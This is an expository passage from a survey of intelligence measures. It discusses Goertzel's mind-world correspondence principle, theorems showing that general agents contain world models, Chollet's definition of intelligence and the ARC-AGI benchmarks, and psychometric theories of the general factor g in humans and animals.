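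The embodied communication prior has one advantage over an arbitrary reference machine because researchers can study what members of existing human communities find easy to convey. But it also favours humans almost by construction. Different things would be easy to convey in a community of programs that exchange files, so its weights would produce a different ranking of agents. Goertzel hoped to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism, but the prior avoids the first better than the second.

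The choice of weights also affects which methods are worth building. Goertzel accepts that techniques such as clustering similar items would be of little interest if every computable goal and environment mattered. They help with some goals but waste time on many others compared with brute-force search. However, they can be very useful for goals that matter to humans, or in our physical universe.

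### The mind-world correspondence principle

If intelligence depends on a particular world and set of goals, an intelligent system's structure might reflect them. Goertzel (2013), in *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle*, proposed that it must do so if the system is to achieve its goals efficiently. In his informal version, there should be a "nice mapping" from sequences of events in the world that lead towards a goal to sequences of states in the mind. The mapping is nice if it preserves how sequences are put together:

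M(W₁ followed by W₂) ≈ M(W₁) followed by M(W₂)

Here W₁ and W₂ are two stretches of events, and M maps each to the corresponding mental states. Making tea, for example, consists of boiling water and then pouring it. In a mind that follows the principle, the states for making tea consist of the states for boiling followed by the states for pouring. In mathematical terms, M is an approximate functor, a mapping that roughly preserves how things combine.

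Such a mind is efficient because it reuses parts. Ten basic activities can form 100,000 different sequences of five. A mind that stored each sequence separately would need 100,000 entries, while one that could combine the activities would need ten, plus a way of joining them.

In a blog post, *Mind World Correspondence Principle* (2011), Goertzel had used the idea to explain why minds seem to contain so many hierarchies. He argued that the world probably contains many hierarchies that matter for people's goals. For instance, a journey consists of streets, and walking down a street consists of steps.

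The principle is plausible but remains a conjecture, and Goertzel left turning it into a precise theorem for later work. It is also hard to test, because someone has to decide what counts as a mental state and how approximate the mapping may be, and loose enough choices would let nearly any successful system fit.

### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned an accurate model of that environment. The model need not be a separate component that someone designed. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent could act intelligently by responding to its surroundings without building a representation of them, because the world is its own best model.

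The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. The agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model approximates all these probabilities.

A basic goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal may require the agent to achieve several of these subgoals in order, and may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random. They also assume that, for every goal up to a certain depth, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is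 its maximum failure rate.

The proof shows how to infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with a probability of 0.7, and an experimenter wants to learn this from an ideal agent. The experimenter offers the agent two goals, and its first action commits it to one of them. The first goal is for the door to open at most r times in ten presses, and the second is for it to open more than r times. If r is 6, the second goal is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 65 per cent. If r is 7, the first is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 62 per cent. The agent therefore switches from the second goal to the first when r rises from 6 to 7, and the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.7. By repeating this for every action and state, the experimenter can recover the whole model.

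An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5, the depth is 101 and the agent may fall 10 per cent short of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points. If it may fall 90 per cent short, the limit is about 22 points, but increasing the depth to 901 brings it back to 7.5. An agent that often fails must therefore still have an accurate model if it has some competence at very long tasks.

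The agent may know much less about rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error can be almost five times the probability, so the agent might treat a rare accident as impossible.

Agents that pursue only immediate results need no model. Such an agent can choose well between two buttons if it knows only which is more likely to work, so its choice doesn't show how likely either one is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a partial estimate of the probabilities from such an agent. By their account, agents need a model when tasks have several steps.

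They also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on varying amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging evidence that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, although the environment was tiny.

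### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that anything inside the agent resembles the environment. A huge table of correct choices would satisfy the theorem. The result is therefore narrower than Goertzel's principle, which concerns the structure of the mind.

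It is still much stronger than the best-known earlier result of this type, the good regulator theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often cite that theorem as proof that anything that can control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way, which is true even of a controller that takes the same action in every state.

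*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds if the agent sometimes chooses at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

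Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The experimenter can ask whether the agent would rather bet on a run of successes or a run of failures. If an event has a probability of 0.1, an ideal agent would bet on 21 failures in a row over a single success, but on a single success over 22 failures. Such comparisons recover the probabilities with an error that shrinks faster as depth increases, and they require the agent to be competent at far fewer goals.

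The theorem also holds if the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to it, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first choice, the best it can do is move at random until the required events happen. The result for hidden environments depends heavily on the definition of a goal. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

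The theorem's most useful feature for the debate about generality is that it requires no weights on the goals. The agent must reach a minimum standard on every goal in the set, so it can't make up for failure at one by excelling at another. Someone still has to choose the set, however, and the proof uses only a small number of rather artificial goals, most of them bets on how often something will happen. An agent could pass all of these and still be unable to do much that people care about, unless it could also use the knowledge implicit in its choices.

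The theorem also concerns many goals in a single environment. An agent that can do anything achievable in three-dimensional space must have learned how that space works, but it might be helpless in 17 dimensions. In Goertzel's terms, it would be general across goals and specialised to one world. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in one environment. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent can achieve every goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp's circuit drives the fan or the reverse, but it needs to know this if someone cuts one of the wires.

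## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the ARC tests

Goertzel's measure and Legg and Hutter's both score an agent by how well it does. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, argued that such scores measure the wrong thing. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills. He published a set of puzzles with the definition, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It has grown into three tests, ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3, and the ARC Prize foundation runs competitions on them.

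### Buying skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's did, or supply as much training data as it needs to become skilled.

Chollet's extreme case is a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its move. The program can barely generalise, but with unlimited data, developers could fill the table densely enough for it to play any video game well. A real program, OpenAI Five, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions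 found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet also considers an engineer who studies one type of IQ question and writes a program to answer it. The program scores highly, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet therefore wants tests of what he calls developer-aware generalisation, which use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. Ordinary machine-learning tests are less strict because they use new examples of a task that the developers know well.

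This is a strong argument against treating success at any fixed, published task as a sign of intelligence. It is weaker against Legg and Hutter, who would accept an enormous table as intelligent if it did well across a huge range of environments. Chollet accepts skill as the right measure when people only want that task done, but he is concerned with systems that have to cope with things nobody planned for.

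### Levels of generalisation

Chollet arranges systems by how far they can depart from what they and their developers have already met.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its developers worked out in advance | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility |
| Local | New examples of a known task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
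| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a range of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A human being |

In 2019 François Chollet thought that deep learning had reached only the local level of generalisation. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks that make up human life. He rejects a further level, universality, as a goal for AI. It would cover every task that anything in our universe could tackle.

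Intelligence tests contain only tasks people can do, so success across all of them doesn't show that human ability extends any further. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus. People can also be good at one problem and bad at its opposite. They can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of cities by eye, but when researchers asked for the longest route, they did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining city. People also pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and not at all in four.

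Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that a measure of intelligence must be tied to some range of tasks. He chooses the human range because it is the only one we can meaningfully assess. Chen considers existing definitions too human-centred to compare people with machines, whereas Chollet calls a human frame of reference necessary. Chollet's examples show that people have limits, as any finite system would, but they don't rule out a wider scale. His practical argument for using the human range is better, since it is hard to see how anyone would write a fair test of tasks that people can't understand.

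### The formula

In Chollet's definition, a system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which handles the task from then on. He attributes skill to this program and intelligence to the process that produced it. He measures everything else against S, the shortest program that does the task well enough. K(S) is the length of S, and K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x.

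- Built-in knowledge is the share of S that the system already has at the start: (K(S) − K(S | starting system)) / K(S).
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by K(S). If it fails to absorb something and meets it again, the information counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S still missing after training: K(S | training solution, starting system) / K(S). The training solution is the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

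Chollet's wording describes generalisation difficulty as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula and his discussion of it require the opposite. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over the ways training might go, weights each task by its value, and averages over the tasks in the chosen scope.

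For example, three systems might all reach a skill of 0.9 on a task whose shortest solution has 1,000 bits. The quick learner and the slow learner both start with 200 relevant bits. The quick one then needs 300 bits of experience, while the slow one needs 1,300 because it requires so many repetitions. The third contains the whole solution from the start.

| System | Skill | Difficulty | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Score |
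|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Ready-made solution | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill would give all three systems the same score. By Chollet's formula, the quick learner is three times as intelligent as the slow one on this task, and the third system has shown no intelligence.

The definition favours Legg and Hutter's quick child over their knowledgeable adult, because the adult's knowledge counts against the adult. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet offers his definition only as a useful guide for research and accepts that others may be valid.

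Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a program that learns to label numbers. It has seen −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task therefore has some generalisation difficulty, because the simplest rule that fits the earlier examples fails on a later one.

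But when the simplest rule keeps working, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. A learner like Lattimore and Hutter's, which always picks the simplest rule that fits, would get no credit for any of its successes. Chollet's reason is that such tasks involve no real novelty. However, the simplest rule can be extremely hard to find, and a physicist who finds one has surely done something intelligent. The formula leaves this out because it measures information but not computation, which Chollet lists only as a possible addition.

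### Choosing the scope and the language

The formula doesn't specify which tasks belong in the scope or how much value each has. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He also limits comparisons to tasks that both systems can learn. If a program can learn only grid puzzles but learns them more efficiently than a person does, it scores as more intelligent, because grid puzzles are the only tasks both can learn. Chollet would report the program's narrow scope separately. The score measures efficiency within a chosen range of tasks, so it reflects generality only if that range is wide.

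Built-in knowledge is even harder to measure, because its size depends on the language the programs are written in, as complexity does in Legg and Hutter's measure. An invented example shows how much this can matter. In one puzzle, a shape moves until it touches another. In a minimal language, the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, with 900 bits defining objects and contact and 100 giving the puzzle's rule. Learner A has the 900 bits built in but has to encounter the rule three times before learning it. Learner B has no built-in knowledge and has to encounter the facts about objects twice before learning them, but learns the rule the first time.

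| Language | A's built-in knowledge + experience | B's built-in knowledge + experience |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0 + 1.9 = 1.9 |
| With commands for objects and contact | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The richer language supplies the 900 bits, so the solution shrinks to 100 bits and knowledge of objects no longer counts. If skill and difficulty are the same for both learners, A is more intelligent when measured in the minimal language, and B is more intelligent when measured in the richer one.

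Chollet also doesn't want to penalise a system for built-in ways of learning, because he thinks these *are* intelligence. But the formula penalises anything in the starting system that shortens the solution, and he admits that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is subjective. Nobody can apply the formula exactly either, because no program can calculate K in general. In practice, he proposes comparing only systems with similar built-in knowledge, and testing them on tasks that need no other knowledge.

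### Core knowledge and the original ARC

For a list of what humans start with, Chollet turned to the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others developed from studies of infants and animals. It has four parts:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
- Agents have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
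- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

ARC puzzles are supposed to need only this. They contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things such as cats. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in each pair. In one puzzle, a red shape slides towards a blue one until they touch. In others, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, remove stray dots, or pick out the object that appears most often. The solver then gets a new input and has to work out the size of the output grid and fill in every cell correctly. The original rules allowed three attempts.

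The 2019 set had 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Three people with high IQs solved every puzzle between them. Chollet acknowledged that he had not calculated the generalisation difficulty of any puzzle or shown that success predicts anything outside the test, and that he wasn't sure the puzzles captured core knowledge correctly. So the original ARC is better described as inspired by his definition than as a measure of intelligence as he defined it.

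He also wanted puzzles that developers couldn't easily mass-produce, so that nobody could get a high score just by generating more training data, but this has not worked. *ARC-GEN* (2025) presents a program that generates more examples in the style of the original puzzles, and the team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet expected a solution to come from program search, in which a computer combines basic operations into candidate programs and keeps those that fit the examples. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, did this with more than a hundred hand-written operations and solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle. This method solved 50 per cent of a public set, whereas GPT-4o solved about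 5 per cent when it answered directly.

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made the largest jump. In December 2024 a preview version scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computation, which cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. OpenAI had trained it partly on ARC's public training puzzles. By September 2026, *PotARCin* (2026) had described ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated and examined whether a system that finds a rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

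Very small networks have also done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. It drafts an answer, then repeatedly runs the draft through the same network to improve it. CompressARC trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. The figures for these two come from ARC Prize. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that trained from scratch in an hour and a half.

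| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | about 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the puzzles more often combine several rules or use a rule that changes with context, which makes blind search less effective. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The released version of o3 scored about 3 per cent.

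Scores then depended heavily on spending per puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, 1,455 teams entered that year's competition, and the best reached 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 a puzzle. A system by the company Poetiq, which had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers, reached 54 per cent for about $30.

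Program search without any neural network has also improved. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program that looks for the shortest description of a puzzle, with some core knowledge built in. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the winning network of 2025, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard, more than either achieved alone.

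A year later, four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85 per cent on the private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent. The foundation released these results on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The systems ran offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several independent agents running on an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent then checks and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many separate choices, including shrinking the model to fit the hardware and training it on records of earlier attempts.

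### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of passive reasoning, since they give the solver all the evidence at once. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

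The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people take on their first encounter with it. This is the closest of the ARC tests to Chollet's formula, because actions are a reasonable stand-in for experience. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. It is the median for those who finished a level, so it leaves out the people who gave up.

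In the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported early scores below 1 per cent for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the best verified score in July at 7.78 per cent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the subsequent improvement came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write down a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent, though the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Scores on public games also do not reliably predict scores on hidden ones, as the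 maker of a leading competition entry told ARC Prize (2026).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a much smaller change. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that settings available to every user were fair, but that harnesses built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, were not. This distinction applies the idea of developer-aware generalisation, because if people write the harness with the test in mind, some of the intelligence behind the score is theirs and not the model's.

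ARC Prize now reports scores for two harnesses, a minimal one in which the model keeps only its own notes and one that uses the model provider's general settings. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the minimal harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the provider's settings, at a cost of $19,000. With the provider's settings, Astra at its highest reasoning level beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and took about half as many actions as the baseline on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in actions to keep distinguishing people from machines. In December, the best competition system reached 72.56 per cent, as Faisal reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with its provider's settings.

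Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, extended it to cover combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. These are very close to what Chollet meant by skill programs.

The result is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games from as little practice as people need. It is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because ARC-AGI-3 counts experience inside the game but not built-in knowledge. Astra had already learned from a vast amount of human writing before it played. The human players had a lifetime of experience too, and nobody knows how to measure the two on one scale. ARC Prize doesn't regard the score as proof of general intelligence, since the games are closed, predictable worlds with fixed goals.

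### When a specialist passes

The Tiny Recursive Model can work out a new grid rule from three examples, but it can't do anything else. Chollet's argument about chess applies directly to it. He notes that people who do well on similar puzzles tend to do well elsewhere, but people solve the puzzles with abilities they also use for other things. If a network has learned only from grid puzzles, its success at them is no reason to expect it to succeed at anything else.

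Vakde points out that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If a narrow learner can solve nearly half of the evaluation puzzles by recombining familiar ideas, those puzzles required less generality than Chollet had hoped. The small networks' low scores on ARC-AGI-2 fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the scores of o3, which could also write essays and computer programs, fell just as steeply.

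A low score can also mislead. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. Changing two settings then tripled its score, although the model stayed the same. In 2019 Chollet speculated that a program able to match people on ARC would have a range close to that of human thought. The tests have been good at exposing particular weaknesses, but a score is a poor guide to a machine's range unless one also knows how the machine achieved it.

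### Worlds with measurable difficulty

Chollet did not measure the difficulty of his puzzles. In October 2026, *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* reported on puzzles whose novelty the experimenters could set exactly. The researchers also wanted to avoid ARC's reliance on human visual habits, such as treating touching cells of one colour as an object.

Each world is a 6 by 6 grid with a set of forbidden patterns, and the task is to fill in the blank cells. Every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once, as in Sudoku, and two to four extra rules come from a pool of 49. One such rule requires each number in row 6 to be three more than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

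The researchers trained a network of about a million parameters on 500 worlds, with 2,000 puzzles from each. One version received no information about the extra rules, another received a symbolic description of them, and a third received two solved grids from the same world. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each version solved completely.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Solved grids |
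|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Pairs of rules never seen together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had all appeared together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with two parts never seen together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

A rule specifies a type, a position, a number and whether it applies to rows or columns. For the hardest test, the network had trained on linked rows and on other rules about columns, but never on linked columns. Giving it an accurate description of the new rule then hurt its performance. The researchers suspect that the network had relied on descriptions throughout training and had never learned to work rules out from the grid. When they blanked out the description for a random half of the training examples, the score on the hardest test rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent.

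The researchers place the first three kinds of novelty within Chollet's local generalisation and describe a new rule as a small step towards broad generalisation. The one small network they tested handled a new rule well only when training had shown it the right parts together. Larger models might do much better, but the researchers did not test any.

Researchers can set difficulty by leaving rules out of training only if they control everything the system is trained on. This is possible with a small network but not with a language model already trained on much of the internet. The difficulty also depends on how the researchers divide rules into parts. If their vocabulary had a command for turning the grid on its side, linked columns would not count as new, because they could be described as linked rows on a turned grid.

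## The general factor in test scores and the generality of one individual

People who do well on puzzles like Chollet's tend to do well on other mental tests too, though this isn't necessarily true of machines. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people show this pattern because every mental test partly measures one general intelligence, which he called g. Psychologists still use a version of his method but disagree about what it measures.

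### Extracting a general factor

Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in different subjects with their ability to tell musical notes apart. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. At one school, marks in classics had a correlation of 0.83 with marks in French and 0.63 even with musical ability. Later researchers have found positive correlations between almost all mental tests.

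The simplest modern way to extract a general factor is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose there are ten tests and every pair correlates at 0.3. If each test's scores have a variance of 1, the total variance is 10. The first component weights all the tests equally, and its variance is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

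or 37 per cent of the total. The other nine components have 7 per cent each. If the tests were uncorrelated, all ten would have 10 per cent.

The first component's share also depends on how many tests there are. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3, the share is 65 per cent for two tests and about 31 per cent for a hundred, so shares from different sets of tests are hard to compare.

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. General factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and g predicts school results, job performance and health. This is strong evidence that g isn't a quirk of any one test, but it doesn't establish what g is. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological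 g, a single capacity that would explain it.

### Separate abilities and the hierarchical model

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published an analysis of 56 tests he had given to 240 students. He described the results with about seven "primary mental abilities" and no general factor. The abilities included verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability, memory and reasoning.

Spearman and Thurstone could disagree because more than one set of factors can describe the same correlations. Suppose two verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. One description has a general factor that affects all four tests, plus a verbal factor and a spatial factor. Another has only a verbal ability and a spatial ability, which correlate at 0.5. Both reproduce the correlations exactly.

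Thurstone's abilities also correlated with one another, so psychologists could extract a general factor from them. This led to hierarchical models, the best known of which is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had distinguished fluid reasoning, which handles unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which people acquire through learning. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and in 1993 proposed three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the combined model as having g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version has 16 broad abilities, including hearing, smell and speed of movement as well as reasoning and knowledge.

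The hierarchy describes the correlations well, but it didn't end the dispute over g. Horn himself accepted the broad abilities and rejected the general factor above them.

### A general factor without a general mechanism

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. In his model, the mind contains many small independent elements and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 100 elements and two tests each draw on 60. They will share about 36, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6.

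If ten tests each draw on 30 of the 100 elements, any two share about nine and correlate at about 0.3. The first component then accounts for about 37 per cent of the variance, as in the earlier example, although there is almost certainly no element that all ten tests use.

In 2009 David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn showed that Thomson's model fits test correlations as well as Spearman's does, so the correlations alone can't show which model is right. Thomson's critics object that nobody has identified the elements. They also point out that tests with little visible overlap, such as vocabulary and copying patterns with blocks, sometimes correlate more strongly than tests that look alike. A defender can reply that how alike two tests look is a poor guide to how many elements they share, but that makes the model harder to test.

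Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child follow an explanation, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. In their model, an ability eventually settles at the level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much it gains from each unit of ability j. With ten abilities, all the Ks independent and every M equal to 0.06, the final levels correlate at 0.3. Three quite different assumptions can therefore produce the same general factor:

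| Explanation | Assumption about the ten tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's g | One shared cause accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each | 0.3 |
| Thomson's sampling | Each draws on 30 of 100 independent elements | about 0.3 |
| Mutualism | Each measures an ability that gains 0.06 from every unit of the others | 0.3 |

The best evidence for mutualism comes from studies that test the same people more than once. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on two occasions. Those with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism also seems to imply that the general factor should be weak in small children and grow stronger as abilities interact. Gilles Gignac tested this in 2014 and found the factor roughly as strong in early childhood as later. Studies of training can test mutualism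 more directly, because if abilities help one another, training one should also improve others.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. They proposed that a test question requires processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, plus some executive processes, such as controlling attention and updating working memory. The executive processes differ between questions but overlap a good deal. A weak process also acts as a bottleneck. Suppose someone's attention is good enough for half the questions in a verbal test and their verbal skill is good enough for 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the person gets 45 per cent right, and perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50 per cent.

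Process overlap theory explains why tests of fluid reasoning, which make heavy demands on attention and working memory, correlate so strongly with g. It also explains why some studies find that tests correlate more strongly among low scorers, since weak executive processes would limit all their results. But tasks meant to measure executive processes often correlate only weakly with one another, and researchers have not agreed on a list of these processes. Critics argue that if nearly every test relies on executive attention, the theory has brought back a general mechanism under another name.

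Savi and colleagues, whom Krakauer cites, view g as an index that summarises a system without causing anything in it, much as a share index summarises a market. None of the evidence rules out a single mechanism, and several of these explanations could be partly true. But all of them predict positive correlations, so the correlations are very weak evidence for a single mechanism.

### General factors in other animals

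The dispute has spread to animal research. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through water, telling odours apart and avoiding a light or noise. One factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance, which for five tasks corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.22.

Results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor among about a hundred chimpanzees, but in 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues found one among 99 chimpanzees using a similar set of tasks.

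In 2017 Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such studies in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*. They concluded that the findings were consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor measured it. They favoured a cultural explanation for its evolution, in which young animals that can learn from others build up a wider range of skills. The journal printed the review with commentaries, many of which disputed the evidence, the step from a factor to a mechanism, or the cultural explanation.

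The sceptics have a good case on the evidence. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, note that animal studies usually have small samples and a narrow range of tasks. A bold or hungry animal may also do better on every task that offers food, which would produce a general factor even if intelligence played no part.

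Some studies compare species rather than individuals. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues found that, across 62 primate species, those with more reports of tool use also tended to have more reports of innovation and learning from others. This doesn't imply that the cleverest tool users within a species are also its best social learners, because differences between species and differences within a species can have separate causes.

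### From a population to one individual

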